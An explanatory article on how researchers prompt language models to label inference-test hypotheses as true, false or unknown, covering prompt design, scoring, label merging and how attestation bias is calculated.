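# Labelling statements true, false or unknown by asking a language model, and whether the labels show what it believes

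## Why inference tests also ask about the hypothesis alone

An attestation label is the answer (true, false or unknown) a language model gives when asked whether a single statement is true. Researchers collect these labels alongside tests of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one piece of text supports another. The labels help them tell whether a model that does well on the test has used the text it was given or has only recognised a statement it would have called true anyway.

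Each item in an inference test has a premise, which is the text the model must reason from, and a hypothesis, which is the statement that the premise may or may not support. The premise entails the hypothesis if a reader who accepts the premise should also accept the hypothesis. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (Li, Hosseini and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the premise "John shopped in IKEA". It entails that John went to the shop, but it doesn't entail that he drove there. The entailment doesn't hold in reverse, since John may have gone to IKEA only to meet a friend.

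A reader knows nothing about John beyond the premise, but may already know whether a hypothesis about public facts is true. Levy and Dagan (2016), in *Annotating Relation Inference in Context via Question Answering*, discuss the premise "Eritrea invaded Ethiopia" and the question of which country borders Ethiopia. Eritrea does border Ethiopia, but the premise doesn't entail this, because countries also invade places they don't border, as in "Italy invaded Ethiopia", which appears in the same collection of text. A reader who knows the map can easily get this wrong by judging whether Eritrea borders Ethiopia instead of whether the premise entails it.

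Much of the time the mistake leaves no trace, because the two questions happen to have the same answer.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct answer | Answer from the hypothesis alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google bought YouTube | Google owns YouTube | Entailment | Entailment |
| Eritrea invaded Ethiopia | Eritrea borders Ethiopia | No entailment | Entailment |
| Italy invaded Ethiopia | Italy borders Ethiopia | No entailment | No entailment |
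| Italy shares a border with Ethiopia | Italy borders Ethiopia | Entailment | No entailment |

A model that ignored every premise would label the Google and Italian invasion items correctly, so correct answers on those two items don't show that a model used the premises. To check, a researcher also needs to know how the model labels each hypothesis without its premise.

### From testing the dataset to testing the model

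Removing the premise began as a check on datasets. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained an existing neural network design for NLI on hypotheses and their correct labels, without the premises. If a dataset tests inference, such a classifier should do no better than a rule that always gives the most common label. It did significantly better on six of the ten datasets they tried. The gap was widest on SNLI, a Stanford dataset of about 550,000 pairs, where the classifier got 69% of test items right and the rule got 34%. On the SPR dataset, the classifier also beat the best published result, by 87% to 81%.

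For SNLI the explanation lies in how people wrote it. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that had to be true, one that might be true and one that had to be false. Captions mostly describe people doing things, and a quick way to contradict them is to put the people to sleep. Poliak and colleagues measured such give-away words with a simple ratio:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

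Of the times the word "sleeping" occurred in the hypotheses, 88% were in hypotheses labelled contradiction, as were all 52 occurrences of "Nobody". In another dataset, bad grammar seems to have given the label away. In samples of 50, 88% of the sentences that the classifier correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed.

In newer datasets, the label can be even easier to predict from the hypothesis alone. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B nearly the same instructions as the SNLI crowd workers and had them write new hypotheses for the same captions. Classifiers that never saw a premise reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the machine-written hypotheses, compared with 72% on the human ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times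 in GPT-4's set, usually to contradict what the people in the caption were doing.

Some of what a classifier can do without premises has nothing to do with sloppy data. On SPR it accepted the hypothesis that some experts were sentient and rejected the hypothesis that a campaign was, which is simply correct about experts and campaigns. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different category of problem: it may count as understanding language, but it is not inference from a premise. They also recall an older view, due to Oren Glickman and Ido Dagan, that entailment is a relevant notion only for hypotheses that are not world facts like "Paris is the capital of France". A probabilistic definition from Glickman and coauthors makes the reason easy to see. On that definition a premise p entails a hypothesis h if and only if it makes h more probable:

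P(h | p) > P(h)

Suppose a premise entails a hypothesis h if and only if it raises the probability of h. Then nothing entails a hypothesis that is already certain. This is probably too loose as a general definition, since news of an invasion makes a shared border more likely without entailing it. But it includes a quantity that an ordinary inference test leaves out, P(h), which is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone has read the premise.

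In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to measure something like that quantity in large language models. They name the hypothesis-only baseline as their inspiration, but they changed it in two ways. They replaced the training with a prompt that contains a few solved examples and then the hypothesis. They also asked whether the hypothesis is true, false or unknown, rather than whether some absent premise entails it.

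These changes make the result evidence about the model rather than the dataset. The 2018 classifier had a whole training set from which to learn that sleeping people signal a contradiction, so its success pointed to a flaw in the dataset. A model with a few examples in its prompt has had far less chance to learn the dataset's patterns. If it answers "true" to "ephedrine is used in medicine", the answer comes from its earlier training, or perhaps from some accident of the prompt. McKenna and colleagues then compared each model's inference test answers for hypotheses it had labelled true with its answers for the rest. The models were more likely to report an entailment when they had labelled the hypothesis true, even if the premise was unrelated to it. The researchers call this attestation bias.

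### The Levy/Holt dataset

The comparison is informative only if the correct answer doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis is true. McKenna and colleagues therefore avoided benchmarks of world knowledge and used the Levy/Holt dataset. Every statement in it has one predicate and two entities, and the premise and hypothesis share the same entities. A typical pair is "Ephedrine is widely used in medicine" and "ephedrine is used in medicine". As here, the entities are often common nouns rather than names. Since only the predicate differs, a reader can answer without knowing what ephedrine is.

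Levy and Dagan built the first version from 573 factual questions, each matched with sentences that might answer it. To avoid the Eritrea problem with human annotators, they hid the name. Crowd workers read "[COUNTRY] invaded Ethiopia" and decided whether that answered the question about borders. Levy and Dagan then put the names back. The ordinary form of the test therefore gives a language model the information that they hid from the people who made the answer key.

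Hiding the names did not prevent other errors in the answer key. Holt (2019), in *Probabilistic Models of Relational Implication*, had three annotators recheck 150 pairs that the crowd had marked as entailments, and they agreed with only 53% of them. Most of the errors were about the direction of entailment. In 49 of the 150 pairs, the hypothesis entailed the premise but not the other way round, as when the crowd accepted that an animal that once lived in America lives there now. To fix this, Holt had new workers judge each pair in both directions, one right after the other. For example, a worker would judge whether a material that is widely used in medicine is used in medicine, and whether a material that is used in medicine is widely used there. With this format, expert agreement rose to 95%.

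Asking both ways also let Holt pick out the pairs in which the entailment holds in only one direction. These pairs make up the directional subset, which McKenna and colleagues used. Each pair appears twice, once in each order. Li and colleagues count 892 entailments and 892 reversals in the test portion. A model that detects only that two statements are about the same thing will give both orders the same answer and do no better than chance.

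The hypotheses in this subset still contain clues to the answer. Li and colleagues repeated the 2018 experiment on it, training a classifier on the hypotheses with the premises blanked out. It reached 48.9% on normalised AUC, a score on which chance is 0% and a perfect ranking is 100%. With the premises restored, the same kind of classifier reached 82.9%. They found it hard to identify the clues by inspection, but the subset's design suggests one possible source. A one-way entailment always runs from a stronger statement to a weaker one, so the correct answer in this subset is "entailment" exactly when the hypothesis is the weaker of the two. A word like "widely" in the hypothesis suggests that it isn't.

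The same asymmetry affects attestation labels. If the two statements in a pair differ in truth, the weaker one must be true, so a model that reported known facts and ignored every premise could score somewhat above chance. McKenna and colleagues recognise that entailment and known fact may coincide in the original items, and they control for this with a second test that swaps in random premises, so that "entailment" is nearly always the wrong answer.

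### Truth, training text, answer and belief

McKenna and colleagues called their measure a "veracity prior" in the first version of their 2023 paper and "attestation bias" in the version published that December, but they put the same question to the models in both. The new name shifted the emphasis from whether a statement is true to whether it appears in the training text. The first version had not separated the two. It introduced the veracity prior as a sign that the training data probably attests a statement, then measured it by asking the model whether the statement was true.

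Neither name quite describes what the researchers observed. At least four claims about a hypothesis are in play:

- It is true.
- It appeared, in some form, in the model's training text.
- The model answers "true" when someone asks about it.
- The model believes it.

Only the model's answer is observed directly. The other three claims are inferences from that answer, and each can be false while the answer stays the same.

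Well-known facts tend to be both widely printed and affirmed by models, so it is easy to miss that being true, being printed and being affirmed are different properties. For other statements, they often differ. Most truths about what ordinary people ate for breakfast never appear in any training text. Falsehoods often appear there. Many books and websites have repeated that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, but a model trained on them may still answer "false", because its training text also included the corrections. A model can also answer "true" to a sentence that was never in its training text. Perhaps no document states that a certain pharmacy in Bologna sells aspirin, but a model could reasonably say that it does, based on what it has learned about pharmacies.

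The abstract of the 2023 paper by McKenna and colleagues reports that models go wrong when the hypothesis "is attested in training data". The researchers judged this by the model's own label for the hypothesis alone. They did not search the training text, because they describe such collections as impractically large, proprietary or both. The label is a sensible guess for famous facts, but a label of "true" for an obscure hypothesis could come from memory of a sentence, from a generalisation or from luck.

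A model's label may not show what it believes. People tick "true" on forms for statements they do not believe, because they are guessing or because it was the first box on the page. A model's answer might likewise depend on the order of the options or on the solved examples that came before. A single answer to a single prompt is therefore not enough to establish a belief. One would need to show at least that the answer stays the same when the wording changes, and that it fits with what the model does when the same fact matters in another task.

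## Asking the question and recording the label

To collect attestation labels, a researcher asks the model about each hypothesis from the inference test without its premise. For the ephedrine pair from the Levy/Holt dataset, that leaves only "ephedrine is used in medicine". In the appendix to the 2023 paper by McKenna and colleagues, the template is the statement followed by three options: A) True, B) Unknown and C) False. The researcher puts three solved examples in the same layout before the hypothesis, one for each answer, and leaves the hypothesis unanswered for the model to label.

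| Statement | Answer given in the prompt | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| Google bought Youtube. | A) True | A widely reported business deal |
| Yoshua Bengio likes oak trees. | B) Unknown | A private taste that few texts would mention |
| The sun rises from the west. | C) False | A contradiction of common knowledge |
| ephedrine is used in medicine. | None | The hypothesis to label |

The model continues the text from there. If it writes "A) True.", the researcher reads the letter A, records the label "true" and counts the hypothesis as attested. The label would be "unknown" if the model chose B and "false" if it chose C, and in either case the hypothesis would count as non-attested.

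The dataset also contains the reversed pair, so "ephedrine is widely used in medicine" needs its own label. A model could easily answer "true" to the weaker statement and "unknown" to the stronger one. How many doctors must prescribe a drug for it to be "widely used" is a matter of opinion. The answer may also depend on the decade, since ephedrine was once a common asthma drug but other drugs have largely replaced it.

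The prompt contains no instructions, so the three solved examples have to show both the format and what "unknown" means. The example labelled "unknown" is about Bengio's taste in trees. He is a famous AI researcher, and a model's training text probably contains a great deal about his work and nothing about which trees he likes, so the example illustrates a complete lack of information. None of the three covers a statement that is probably true, or one that was true thirty years ago, so how a model labels those depends on its earlier training.

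### The published wordings

The main text of the first version of the 2023 paper gives the query as the hypothesis followed by "is this true or false?", but the example in its appendix has no question. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) restored a question in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, where they needed attestation labels to measure whether their training had made models rely less on remembered facts. Their prompt has "Is that true or false?" after each statement, followed by the same three options, and uses the same three solved examples.

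Cheng and colleagues took the added question from their inference prompt, which has the form "If [premise], then [hypothesis]. Is that true or false?" and offers only True and False as answers. For the attestation question, they dropped the premise and added "Unknown", reasoning that a model may be unable to determine whether the hypothesis is true.

This wording asks "true or false?" but allows a third answer, "unknown". It might push a model towards answering true or false, although the oak-tree example works against that by showing "Unknown" as an acceptable reply to the same question. Asking "Is this statement true, false or unknown?" would remove the conflict. But the wording that Cheng and colleagues chose makes the two prompts end in the same way, so a difference between a model's two answers is less likely to come from a difference in phrasing.

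Both studies also make option A the affirmative answer to both questions. It is "True" when the question is about the hypothesis alone, and "Entailment" or "True" when it is about the inference. If a model tends to choose A when unsure, then on unfamiliar items it would call the hypothesis true and also report an entailment, and the two answers would agree because of that tendency rather than because of memory. Researchers can guard against this by reversing the options in one of the prompts or shuffling them from item to item. However, a fixed order is easy to report and repeat, and True, Unknown, False reads naturally as a scale with the undecided answer in the middle.

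The exact wording of the prompt is hard to recover from the 2025 paper by Cheng and colleagues. They write that their attestation examples include explanations, but the printed examples contain only the answers. The printed prompt also ends after the third example, without a statement for the model to label. Anyone repeating the work should check their released code.

### Solved examples or none

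McKenna and colleagues chose to include solved examples in their prompts after also trying prompts without any (zero-shot prompts). They compared the two on the entailment question, using a measure on which guessing would score 50%. LLaMA, which was not trained to follow instructions, scored 56.6% without examples and 65.0% with four. GPT-3.5, which was, rose from 64.5% to 74.6%.

It would be hard to choose an attestation prompt in the same way. Researchers can see which entailment prompt gets more items right because the entailment question has an answer key. There is no such key for which statements a particular model should label "unknown". Researchers could check the "true" and "false" labels against the facts, but a prompt might produce more correct labels just by encouraging the model to guess.

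The prompt for a model like LLaMA almost has to include examples, since without them the model might well continue a bare statement with another statement. Current chat models can follow an instruction to reply with a letter. For them, a sentence defining "unknown" might work better than three examples, which can shift the answers in unintended ways. The Google example, for instance, might make a model more likely to label other statements about companies buying companies as true. If the inference prompt has solved examples, though, keeping examples in the attestation prompt too has some value, because the model then answers both questions under similar conditions.

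### Reading the answer

The simplest way to get a label is to read the letter the model writes. McKenna and colleagues read most of their entailment answers this way, after finding that the models always replied with A, B or C on the development items. This method works with any model, including those offered only through a commercial interface.

The letter doesn't show how close the decision was. Suppose a model's probabilities for the next letter are 0.45 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.15 for C. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), it writes A. It would also write A if the probability of A were 0.98, and the hypothesis would go into the attested group in either case.

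If the model's probabilities are available, a researcher can turn the answer into a score. For some of their entailment results, McKenna and colleagues used this one:

S = 0.5 + 0.5 × p, if the model writes A

S = 0.5 − 0.5 × p, if the model writes B or C

Here p is the probability of the letter that the model wrote. The formula leaves out the other letters because some commercial models didn't reveal their probabilities. Applied to the attestation answer above, it gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.725, although A had less than half of the probability. That needn't matter if the score serves only to rank items, but with three options even the ranking can go wrong. Take a second hypothesis with 0.46 on A, 0.47 on B and 0.07 on C. The model writes B, and the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.47 = 0.265. The second hypothesis ranks far below the first even though its probability for A is slightly higher. (With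 two options whose probabilities add up to one, this can't happen.)

It is better to compare all the options directly where the model allows it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, do this for any fixed set of answers. They add up the probabilities of the different ways of phrasing each answer, and then rescale the totals so that they sum to one:

P(answer) = p(answer) / sum of p over all the answers in the set

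For attestation labels, the set of answers would be "true", "unknown" and "false". Their probabilities depend on the chosen wording. "Cannot be determined" will tend to get less probability than "true", partly because it is longer and the model could have continued differently at each extra token. Single-letter answers avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues say that such a distribution describes the model's preference among the specified answers and is not a measure of belief in general.

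Another method is to skip the question and measure the statement's perplexity, which reflects how predictable the statement is to the model. McKenna and colleagues considered this but decided against it because perplexity was not available for the GPT-3 series. The method needs no answer options or examples. But a true statement in unusual words can be less predictable than a false one in ordinary words, so perplexity reflects both how familiar the wording is and what the model has learned about the facts.

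### One answer or several

Asking the same question twice under greedy decoding doesn't test how firm the answer is, because the procedure is deterministic and the model produces the same text again. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about continuing a greedy answer from partway through.

Repeated answers are informative when the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. In the ephedrine example, a hundred draws would give about 45 As, give or take five. When the answer is a single letter, this only estimates probabilities that a single query to an open model would give directly. Sampling is more useful when the probabilities aren't available, or when the model writes out some reasoning first, because the reasoning may then differ from sample to sample.

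### Direct answers and reasoning models

The attestation prompts printed in both studies have the model give its answer letter immediately. This suits the labels' original purpose, since a label meant to show whether the model recognises a statement should probably come from a quick answer.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If they do so in the inference test, a label from a quick answer may not match how they work there. Reasoning can also change where the label comes from, since it gives the model more chance to work out whether a statement it never memorised is true.

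Zhang and colleagues measured when the answer becomes settled in responses of this kind. They gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write a few lines of working before a final verdict. At every token before the verdict, they calculated how the model divided probability between the two possible verdicts. They counted the answer as settled once the eventual verdict had at least 88% of the probability and remained the more probable of the two from then on. On average this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, which itself came after roughly 37 to 54 tokens.

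The model's probabilities settled on the answer it was going to give, whether or not that answer was correct. In the hardest task, which asked whether one sum was larger than another, the model was right 84% of the time. In eight of its wrong responses, the probabilities had settled on the wrong verdict an average of about 19 tokens before the model gave it. Probabilities read shortly before the verdict were therefore no more accurate than the written answer.

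A researcher who takes the probabilities before any reasoning and the letter after it may still get two different labels for one hypothesis, and should report which of them counts. It is unclear how far the result applies to attestation. Checking whether a sum is even requires a calculation that the model performs as it writes, but recalling that ephedrine is a medicine may not. The result also comes from a 4-billion-parameter model, which is far smaller than the leading reasoning models.

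Reasoning also makes the answer harder for a script to find. A response might contain "it is true that ephedrine has side effects" several lines before the verdict, and a script that looked for the first "true" would record that instead. Zhang and colleagues' measurements depended on this step. When they repeated the experiment with templates that let the script identify the verdict cleanly, the preference still settled early, but by fewer tokens. Asking for the verdict on a fixed last line helps. A response with no usable verdict is a formatting failure, and the researcher should record it as missing rather than as "unknown".

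Web search should be off throughout. With search on, almost any current model could confirm that ephedrine is a medicine, and the label would depend on what the web contained that day. The label would no longer help explain how the model behaved in an inference test taken without search.

### What "unknown" may express

The oak-tree example suggests that "unknown" means having no information, but a model might choose it for several other reasons.

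The evidence for a statement may be weak or conflicting. Several ancient cities claimed to be Homer's birthplace, so a model asked whether he was born in Smyrna has plenty of conflicting text to draw on. A statement may also leave out details needed to judge it. McKenna and colleagues use the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas" as a sample item. Two politicians called George Bush have had ties to Texas, and both left office long before anyone asked a language model about the statement. Whether it is true depends on which man it refers to and whether a retired politician still counts as a politician.

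Other statements are contested. Governments disagree about whether "Kosovo is a country" is true, and a model may answer "unknown" to avoid taking a side. A model may also have learned to be cautious about a whole subject, such as medicine. It might be able to explain that kanamycin is an antibiotic and still decline to affirm another of the sample hypotheses, "kanamycin is useful in infections", because the statement specifies neither the infection nor the patient.

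Small changes to the question can distinguish some of these cases. If a model answers "unknown" about George Bush but "true" to "George W. Bush was the Governor of Texas in 1998", the missing name or date was probably the problem. If it answers "unknown" about kanamycin but calls it an antibiotic when asked what kanamycin is, caution is a better explanation than ignorance. Rewording the question should not help with the statement about Bengio and the oak trees.

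A model may answer "unknown" because it has no information about a hypothesis or because it is cautious. The label puts the hypothesis in the non-attested group in both cases, but the difference matters for inference tests. A model with no information can rely only on the premise, or perhaps on the general plausibility of the words. A cautious model may have a good deal of relevant information, which could still affect its answer to the inference question.

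### Merging "unknown" with "false"

Both studies reduce the three labels to two by counting "true" as attested and both "false" and "unknown" as not attested. McKenna and colleagues also record both "neutral" and "contradiction" answers to the inference question as "no entailment", because the Levy/Holt answer key has only two categories. No similar constraint requires researchers to merge "unknown" with "false".

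The labels "false" and "unknown" describe nearly opposite situations. A model needs information about where the sun rises to label "The sun rises from the west" false. If memory affects the inference answers, remembered information that contradicts a hypothesis should make the model less likely to answer "entailment", while a lack of information should have no effect. Merging the two labels makes these cases impossible to tell apart.

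Some simple algebra makes the loss clear. Let T, U and F be the rates at which a model reports an entailment for hypotheses that it labels true, unknown and false, and let w be the share of non-attested hypotheses labelled "unknown". The gap between the attested and non-attested groups is then

gap = T − [w × U + (1 − w) × F]

which rearranges to

gap = (T − U) + (1 − w) × (U − F)

T − U is the effect of affirming a hypothesis rather than having no view on it, and U − F is the effect of having no view rather than denying it. The merged gap includes all of the first effect and part of the second, and how large that part is depends on how often the model answers "unknown".

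Suppose two models both report an entailment for 40% of the hypotheses they label true, 20% of those they label unknown and 5% of those they label false. The first model labels 80% of its non-attested hypotheses unknown and the rest false, so it reports an entailment for 17% of them, and its gap is 40 − 17 = 23 percentage points. The second labels only 20% unknown and the rest false, so it reports an entailment for 8%, and its gap is 40 − 8 = 32 points. A reader who saw only the gaps would conclude that the second model was considerably more biased, even though both models report entailments at the same rate for each label.

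One reason to merge "false" and "unknown" is that the original research hypothesis was about statements that a model affirms, so it is natural to compare "true" with everything else. Another is that a rare label gives an unreliable rate. If a model labels only 30 hypotheses false and reports an entailment for 20% of them, the standard error on that 20% is about 7 percentage points. But a researcher can publish the gap between "true" and the merged labels along with the three separate rates and the number of hypotheses behind each.

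### How often models guess

How often a model says "unknown" depends partly on its readiness to guess, and here current models differ enormously. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a benchmark of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" leaves aside the questions that a model answers correctly and looks at the rest:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

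A model that always guesses and never gives a partial answer has a hallucination rate of 100%, whatever its accuracy. In the December 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, shared the lowest rate, 4%. Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, had the highest accuracy, with 79% of answers correct. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, was 67. That implies it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it didn't get 21% right, its hallucination rate was roughly 57%.

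A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, which is tiny by current standards, had a rate of 8%, the lowest after the two Gemini models. A year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) had also found that models that knew more didn't necessarily guess less. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate then, at 28%, while the most accurate models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tended to guess when they didn't know the answer.

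Training is a likely cause of the differences. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, Jackson, Keating and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance, and that this reinforces overconfidence in the later stages of training. The incentive is easy to write down. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and "unknown" earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − k × (1 − p) on average, which is positive only when

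p > k / (1 + k)

With no penalty for wrong answers (k = 0), any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. With k = 3, answering is worthwhile only if that chance is above 75%. An attestation prompt doesn't specify a penalty, so different models may apply different thresholds. Suppose two models would both rate a hypothesis as 70% likely to be true. If one has a threshold of 60% and the other 90%, the first labels it true (attested) and the second labels it unknown (non-attested).

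The benchmark's rates don't translate directly into rates of "unknown" on an attestation prompt. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 open-answer questions. A model's best guess on such a question might have only a 10% chance of being right, whereas if the only answers besides "unknown" are "true" and "false", the better of the two always has at least a 50% chance. The benchmark's net score weighs a wrong answer as heavily as a correct one (k = 1), so answering "unknown" to a true-or-false question would never raise a model's expected score. A model could therefore often leave open-answer questions unanswered and still pick "true" or "false" for nearly every hypothesis.

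The 2023 study gives a little direct evidence that thresholds differ between models on the attestation prompt itself. McKenna and colleagues replaced the entities in the hypotheses with placeholders such as "location X", which left most of the hypotheses with no definite truth value. GPT-3.5 labelled two of them true, while LLaMA labelled 6.2% true and PaLM 3.9%.

Thresholds can also change sharply from one model to its successor. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate on the earlier version of the benchmark fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by only 4 points. If attestation labels changed in the same way, the newer model would label as "unknown" many hypotheses that the older one had labelled true or false. Each change from "false" to "unknown" would raise w in the formula above,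 so the merged gap could shrink even if the newer model responded to affirmed, denied and unfamiliar hypotheses exactly as the older one had.

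## Dividing the test items and calculating the bias

Once every hypothesis has a label, researchers can divide the test items in two ways. The first uses the label alone. An item is attested if the model labelled its hypothesis true and non-attested if it didn't. The second compares the label with the answer key, treating "attested" as a prediction of entailment and "non-attested" as a prediction of no entailment. An item is consistent if that prediction is right and adversarial if it is wrong.

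The two divisions are easy to confuse, because an attested item may be either consistent or adversarial. McKenna and colleagues illustrate the second division with one pair of statements about Google and one about Apple. Reversing each pair gives four items in total, which cover every combination.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Correct answer | Division by label | Division by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
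| Google bought YouTube | Google owns YouTube | True | Entailment | Attested | Consistent |
| Google owns YouTube | Google bought YouTube | True | No entailment | Attested | Adversarial |
| Apple owns Samsung | Apple bought Samsung | False | No entailment | Non-attested | Consistent |
| Apple bought Samsung | Apple owns Samsung | False | Entailment | Non-attested | Adversarial |

(Owning doesn't entail buying, since a company can own something that it built itself.)

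Google both bought and owns YouTube, so reversing the first pair changes the correct answer but not the label. Any pair whose two statements get the same label supplies one consistent item and one adversarial item, so only pairs with two different labels can make the subsets differ in size. Both items are consistent if the model affirms only the weaker statement of such a pair, and adversarial if it affirms only the stronger one. GPT-3.5's labels made 947 of the 1,784 test items consistent and 837 adversarial, so the pairs in which it affirmed only the weaker statement outnumbered those in which it affirmed only the stronger one by 55. A rule that copied GPT-3.5's labels and ignored the premises would therefore get 53% of the items right.

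### The gap on the original items

One way to look for attestation bias is to compare how often a model answers "entailment" for attested and non-attested items. On the original test items, GPT-3.5 gave that answer for 77.6% of the attested items and 63.6% of the non-attested ones, a gap of 14 percentage points.

Some gap would appear even in a model that made no mistakes, because the attested group contains a larger share of real entailments. To find out how large that gap would be, one needs the sizes of the two groups. McKenna and colleagues don't give them, but their other figures imply them. GPT-3.5 found 92.3% of the real entailments (its recall), and 62.4% of its "entailment" answers were correct (its precision). Half of the items are entailments, so the share of all items on which it answered "entailment" was

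0.5 × 0.923 / 0.624 = 74.0%

That overall rate is the average of 77.6% and 63.6%, weighted by group size. If a is the attested share of the items, then

77.6 × a + 63.6 × (1 − a) = 74.0

which gives a = 0.74. (The two 74s are a coincidence.) The same calculation on a second run, in which the researchers added an instruction to the prompt, also gives 0.74. So GPT-3.5 labelled roughly 1,320 hypotheses true and 460 false or unknown.

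Together with the surplus of 55 pairs, these sizes imply that about 52% of the attested items were real entailments, compared with 44% of the non-attested ones. A perfect model that happened to give the same labels would therefore have shown a gap of about 8 points without any bias. GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" on about 56% of the items where that was wrong, so the imbalance probably explains only about 3 points of its 14-point gap. But the better a model is at inference, the more of its gap on the original items comes from correct answers, so the gap is a poor way to compare a weak model with a strong one.

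### Replacing the premise at random

The random-premise test removes most of this problem. McKenna and colleagues kept each hypothesis and its two entities but replaced the premise's predicate with one drawn at random from the premises in the development set. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", and the hypothesis remained "George Bush is a politician from Texas". To keep the new sentences natural, they sorted entities into 48 types, such as person and location, and drew only predicates that take the same types as the original. A premise of the form "[medicine] is indicated for patients with [disease]" could therefore become "[medicine] does not cure [disease]".

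Since one random predicate rarely entails another, the researchers set the correct answer to "no entailment" for every item. This also makes the two divisions the same, because every attested item is adversarial (its label suggests "entailment") and every non-attested item is consistent.

Some of the new premises entail their hypotheses by accident. When the researchers inspected the new pairs by hand, they judged 86.6% to be non-entailing and 9.6% to be accidental entailments, and couldn't decide about the other 3.8%. A careful reader would therefore correctly answer "entailment" on about a tenth of the items.

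GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" on 41.3% of the attested items and 18.8% of the non-attested ones. The ratio and the difference are

41.3 / 18.8 = 2.2

41.3 − 18.8 = 22.5 percentage points

The difference is the quantity that Cheng and colleagues later named AttBias.

If the accidental entailments are spread evenly over the two groups, they add the same amount to both rates and don't affect the difference. They probably aren't spread quite evenly, because a weak hypothesis, such as "Google has dealings with YouTube", follows from many premises and is also more likely to be true. In the worst case, every accidental entailment would be in the attested group and GPT-3.5 would have answered "entailment" on all of them. Removing those 171 or so pairs (9.6% of 1,784) would lower its rate on attested items to (545 − 171) / (1,320 − 171), or 32.5%, which still leaves a gap of nearly 14 points. Removing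 the undecided pairs in the same way would leave a gap of about 9.5 points. So if the manual check is representative, real entailment can't explain the whole difference, and on any likely distribution it explains only a small part. Researchers could settle this by publishing the results of the manual check separately for attested and non-attested items.

### Ratio and difference

A ratio and a difference calculated from the same two rates can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model answers "entailment" on 10% of attested and 4% of non-attested random-premise items, and another does so on 60% and 40%. The first has the higher ratio (2.5 against 1.5) but by far the smaller difference (6 points against 20). If b is the rate on non-attested items and d is the difference, then

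ratio = (b + d) / b = 1 + d / b

The rankings disagree whenever one model has a smaller d than the other and its b is smaller by an even larger factor. This is most likely when one of the models rarely answers "entailment".

The 2023 paper contains a small reversal of this kind. McKenna and colleagues added an instruction telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true, and the rates on the random-premise test fell to 39.0% and 17.6%. The bias shrank from 22.5 to 21.4 points when measured as a difference but grew from 2.20 to 2.22 when measured as a ratio. Both changes are tiny, and the researchers sensibly concluded that the model had only become slightly more reluctant to answer "entailment".

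The difference between the two rates, AttBias, shows how many extra errors to expect on attested statements. The ratio is more useful for finding out whether a change to a model reduced the bias or just made the model more cautious. If training cuts a model's rates from 40% and 20% to 20% and 10%, AttBias is halved but the ratio is still 2.

Ratios, though, depend on which answer one counts. GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely to answer "entailment" when it had labelled the hypothesis true, and 1.4 times as likely to answer "no entailment" when it hadn't (81.2% against 58.7%). The difference is 22.5 points either way. Ratios are also unstable when the lower rate is close to zero, as it may well be for current models. Publishing both rates lets readers calculate either the ratio or the difference.

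### The definition of AttBias and its 0.5 condition

Cheng and colleagues define AttBias as a difference between two conditional probabilities:

AttBias = P("entailment" | attested) − P("entailment" | non-attested)

Each term is the share of a group's items on which the model answers "entailment". However, the text below the formula describes the calculation differently, as the proportion of "entailment" answers that fall within the attested set compared with the non-attested set. Read literally, that is the probability that an item is attested given that the model answered "entailment", which depends heavily on the group sizes.

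For GPT-3.5, the formula gives a difference of 22.5 points and the other reading gives 72. The model answered "entailment" on about 545 attested random-premise items and 87 non-attested ones, and the 72 points are the gap between those groups' shares of the "entailment" answers, 86% and 14%. On this second reading, a model that ignored the labels and answered "entailment" on 30% of each group would still show a difference of 48 points, because about three quarters of the hypotheses are attested. The formula is the sensible definition and very likely the one the researchers used.

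The calculation also has a condition that is harder to interpret. It applies when the models "achieve the same accuracy rate", which a footnote sets to 0.5. If this means accuracy on the random-premise test, each model must answer "entailment" on exactly half of the items, because "no entailment" is always the correct answer there. A model's overall rate of "entailment" answers is a weighted average of its rates in the two groups, so any model with a positive AttBias would have to answer "entailment" on more than half of its attested items. If the condition means accuracy on the original items, every model would have to score at the level of guessing.

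0.5 is perhaps more likely to be a threshold on the model's score. With only two options, a score above 0.5 means that the model's answer is the affirmative one, so applying the threshold would be the same as taking each model's written answer. The models would then differ in accuracy and in how often they answer "entailment".

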